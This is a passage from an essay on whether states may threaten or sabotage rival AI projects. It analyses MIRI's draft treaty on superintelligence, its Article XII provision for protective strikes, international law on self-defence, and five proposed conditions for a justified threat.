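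The attack would probably not prevent the disaster either, since other companies and countries would carry on. Yudkowsky argues in his title that only law can stop them all. A reader who had reviewed research on protest movements was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Another reader objected that successful violent movements intimidate people into not calling them violent, and that few academics want to publish a paper favouring such movements. The evidence may therefore be biased, but it doesn't support the claim that violence is necessary.

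In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred raise a similar doubt about letting AI accidents happen in order to win support for a ban. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the risk of serious harm for a goal that may never be reached and may not be needed to prevent catastrophe. The doubt is stronger when someone causes the harm rather than allowing it.

Some readers worried that if violence is wrong only because it fails, it would be right whenever it worked. Yudkowsky denied this and referred them to an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it, he argues that people deceive themselves so easily about when breaking a rule serves the greater good that they should keep the rule even when breaking it seems best. Government officials deceive themselves too, so his argument also gives A a reason to let others check its judgement.

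### The draft agreement

A treaty could provide that check. In November 2025 a team at MIRI published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and would let inspectors monitor large groups of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of the agreement that many people have called for.

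Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. The action may be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike. It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member must also publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, identifies its targets and commits the member to stop once stated conditions are met. The member may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

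A coalition member doesn't need permission before acting. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions or make the member give up AI hardware.

The weakness is the council's membership. At first the only members would be the United States and China, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus. If a finding against a member counts as such a decision, each country could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The two countries best able to attack would then escape the real review that a smaller country would face for a rash attack.

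Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but they prefer to be explicit because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone understands the consequences. They add that writing the threat down lets them say when it may be carried out and guard against abuse. This last reason is the better one morally, because frightened states might attack each other's projects even without a treaty, and they would have made no promise to explain themselves, spare territory or stop.

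An explicit clause also lets states consent in advance. Under Article XII, members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. If B signs this and then secretly crosses the line, it can hardly complain that A had no right to interfere, just as a tenant whose lease allows the landlord to enter in case of fire can hardly complain when the landlord does so.

### States that never joined

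The draft permits the same actions against countries outside the agreement. But under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it, so A and its allies can't bind B by signing one among themselves.

Scher and colleagues and *Article XII*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeal instead to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system isn't an armed attack. A treaty can't remove this limit, because a state's obligations under the Charter override its other agreements.

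Countries that leave the agreement would also remain subject to Protective Actions. They would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over their large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. The draft cites as a precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the Charter, which North Korea had accepted when it joined the UN, so the case supports the Council's authority rather than that of a group of treaty members.

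Abecassis describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance between former rivals, formed against an urgent danger to all of them. Such an alliance can make its members stronger and may make their judgement less partial, but it can't give them a right that none of them had before. If neither A nor its ally may bomb B's site, forming an alliance doesn't entitle them to do it.

MIRI argues that the agreement could succeed without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter outsiders. This is mainly a claim about power, but authority is also easier to justify when the coalition acts by withholding chips. It doesn't owe outsiders any chips, so it needs much less authority to refuse to sell them than to destroy the ones outsiders already have.

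As we saw, B probably has no right to run a serious risk of losing control of its system, whatever it has signed. But the limit of 10²⁴ calculations is only the coalition's cautious guess at where the danger begins. The draft estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many.

The draft also provides that unauthorised development beyond the limits is "assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Members can accept that assumption when they join, but it is unfair to impose it on B, which hasn't joined and might be training a system to forecast the weather. The coalition should let B show that its project is harmless, or offer it terms it could reasonably accept. Taiwan, for example, isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it allows international inspections of its nuclear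 facilities.

### Racing while telling others to stop

Suppose A's own project has already passed the line A has drawn for B. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed two ways to silence a critic without denying that the criticised act was wrong. One is to point out that the critic does the same thing, and the other is to point out that the critic helped bring it about. B might be able to make both replies, since A is racing too and B may be racing out of fear of A.

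Neither reply shows that B's project is safe. A drunk man is in no position to lecture another drunk man about road safety, but he may still take the other man's car keys. Likewise, A's hypocrisy weakens its right to complain about B, but it doesn't settle whether A may disable the site.

Hypocrisy matters more for the threat than for the attack. When A makes the threat, it asks B to accept a limit for everyone's safety, and B can reasonably resent hearing this from a state that ignores the same limit. Global Times shows the same kind of resentment in its reply to Stokes's report, where it asks why American media "pounce" on harsh language from China but ignore extreme voices at home. If the accusation is accurate, the American press has a double standard, but that doesn't show whether a strike would be wrong.

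A's racing can, however, make an attack wrong for a different reason. A can't claim that sabotage is a last resort until it has offered to stop its own project. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 19%, and disabling B's site would reduce it to 10%. A could reduce it just as much by stopping its own project, without starting a war. If B was racing only out of fear, it might then stop too, and the risk would fall to almost nothing.

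### If B makes the same threat

B could make the same announcement with the two countries' names swapped. If A's reasons justify its threat, they seem to justify B's too. This looks like a serious objection, because a principle that entitled two states to attack each other would be poorly suited to keeping the peace. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that a war can't be just on both sides, although ignorance may excuse the side that is in the wrong.

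The objection has little force if A says that neither country may cross the line. B's threat then enforces the same rule against A, and A has no reason to object. The draft agreement works this way. By signing it, the United States would accept that China might sabotage an American data centre that broke the limits, and would promise not to retaliate. Americans who support threatening China could ask themselves whether they would accept these terms.

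If A says that only B must stop, B can say the opposite just as confidently, so A has to name a relevant difference between them. Starting first is not a relevant difference, because a lead gives nobody the right to exclude others. If A is a democracy, that may affect what it would do with its power, but a democracy can lose control of an AI system as easily as a dictatorship can. A may believe that its engineers are more careful, which would matter if true, but B has no reason to take A's word for it.

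A has a better case if it has opened its own sites to inspectors and B refuses to do the same, or if B has broken an agreement that A has kept. B can escape a threat based on either of these differences by changing its conduct, but it can't escape one based on its having started second.

### Five conditions

Even if A has a just cause and sabotage is a last resort, these arguments suggest five further conditions for a permissible threat:

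1. The red line is public, and outsiders can verify whether B has crossed it.
2. A accepts the same limit at home.
3. B has an available way to comply.
4. A threatens the least harmful means that would work.
5. Somebody other than A reviews A's judgement.

A public red line gives B the chance to avoid the attack, a feature Yudkowsky values in law. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so their draft limits the number of calculations used in training instead. This limit is easier to verify but will also catch some harmless projects, so the draft allows exceptions for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

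Making a threat public isn't enough if B doesn't believe it. In 1939 Britain promised to defend Poland, but the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, persuaded Hitler that the British were bluffing. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the German embassy in London helped by supplying translations from British newspapers that favoured appeasement. If A's leaders threaten B abroad but assure their own voters that they would never act, B may make the same mistake.

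Accepting the limit at home answers both the charge of hypocrisy and the symmetry objection. It is also good evidence of sincerity because it requires a sacrifice. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, which a government that only wanted to win the race would be unlikely to do. In an extreme emergency, A might be permitted to stop B even though A had been racing too. But a standing threat is a policy that A has had time to think about, so A can't use an emergency as an excuse for exempting itself.

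B can't comply if it crossed the line before A announced it, or if a company in B has crossed it without the government's knowledge. A should therefore give B a way to return to compliance. Under the draft, a member that discovers a forbidden training run must report it and halt it, and A could treat the same steps by B as full compliance. A must also make no further demands once B has stopped, because B would then learn that compliance doesn't protect it.

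The draft's provision on using the least harmful means is too weak. It calls for members to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and a commander can nearly always say that warning the technicians would endanger the mission. A better rule would forbid killing researchers and require a warning before any strike on a staffed building. B might exploit this rule by refusing to evacuate the building, and A would then have to find another method or forgo the attack.

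Outside review is the hardest condition to meet. It is better done before an attack, since a later finding that A was wrong can't undo any deaths. The draft gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A large training run takes weeks or months, so there would often be time for these steps before an attack. Review afterwards could then be reserved for real emergencies.

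Rivals reviewing each other might reach no decision, or each might overlook the other's attacks on weaker countries. Countries with no AI project would make better reviewers, because they would suffer from either a catastrophe or a war and would gain little if A or B won the race. The draft lets the council invite other members to its discussions, but only council members can vote. The United States and China might refuse to give these countries a vote. If both agreed, A would have to persuade countries with little to gain from B's loss before it attacked.
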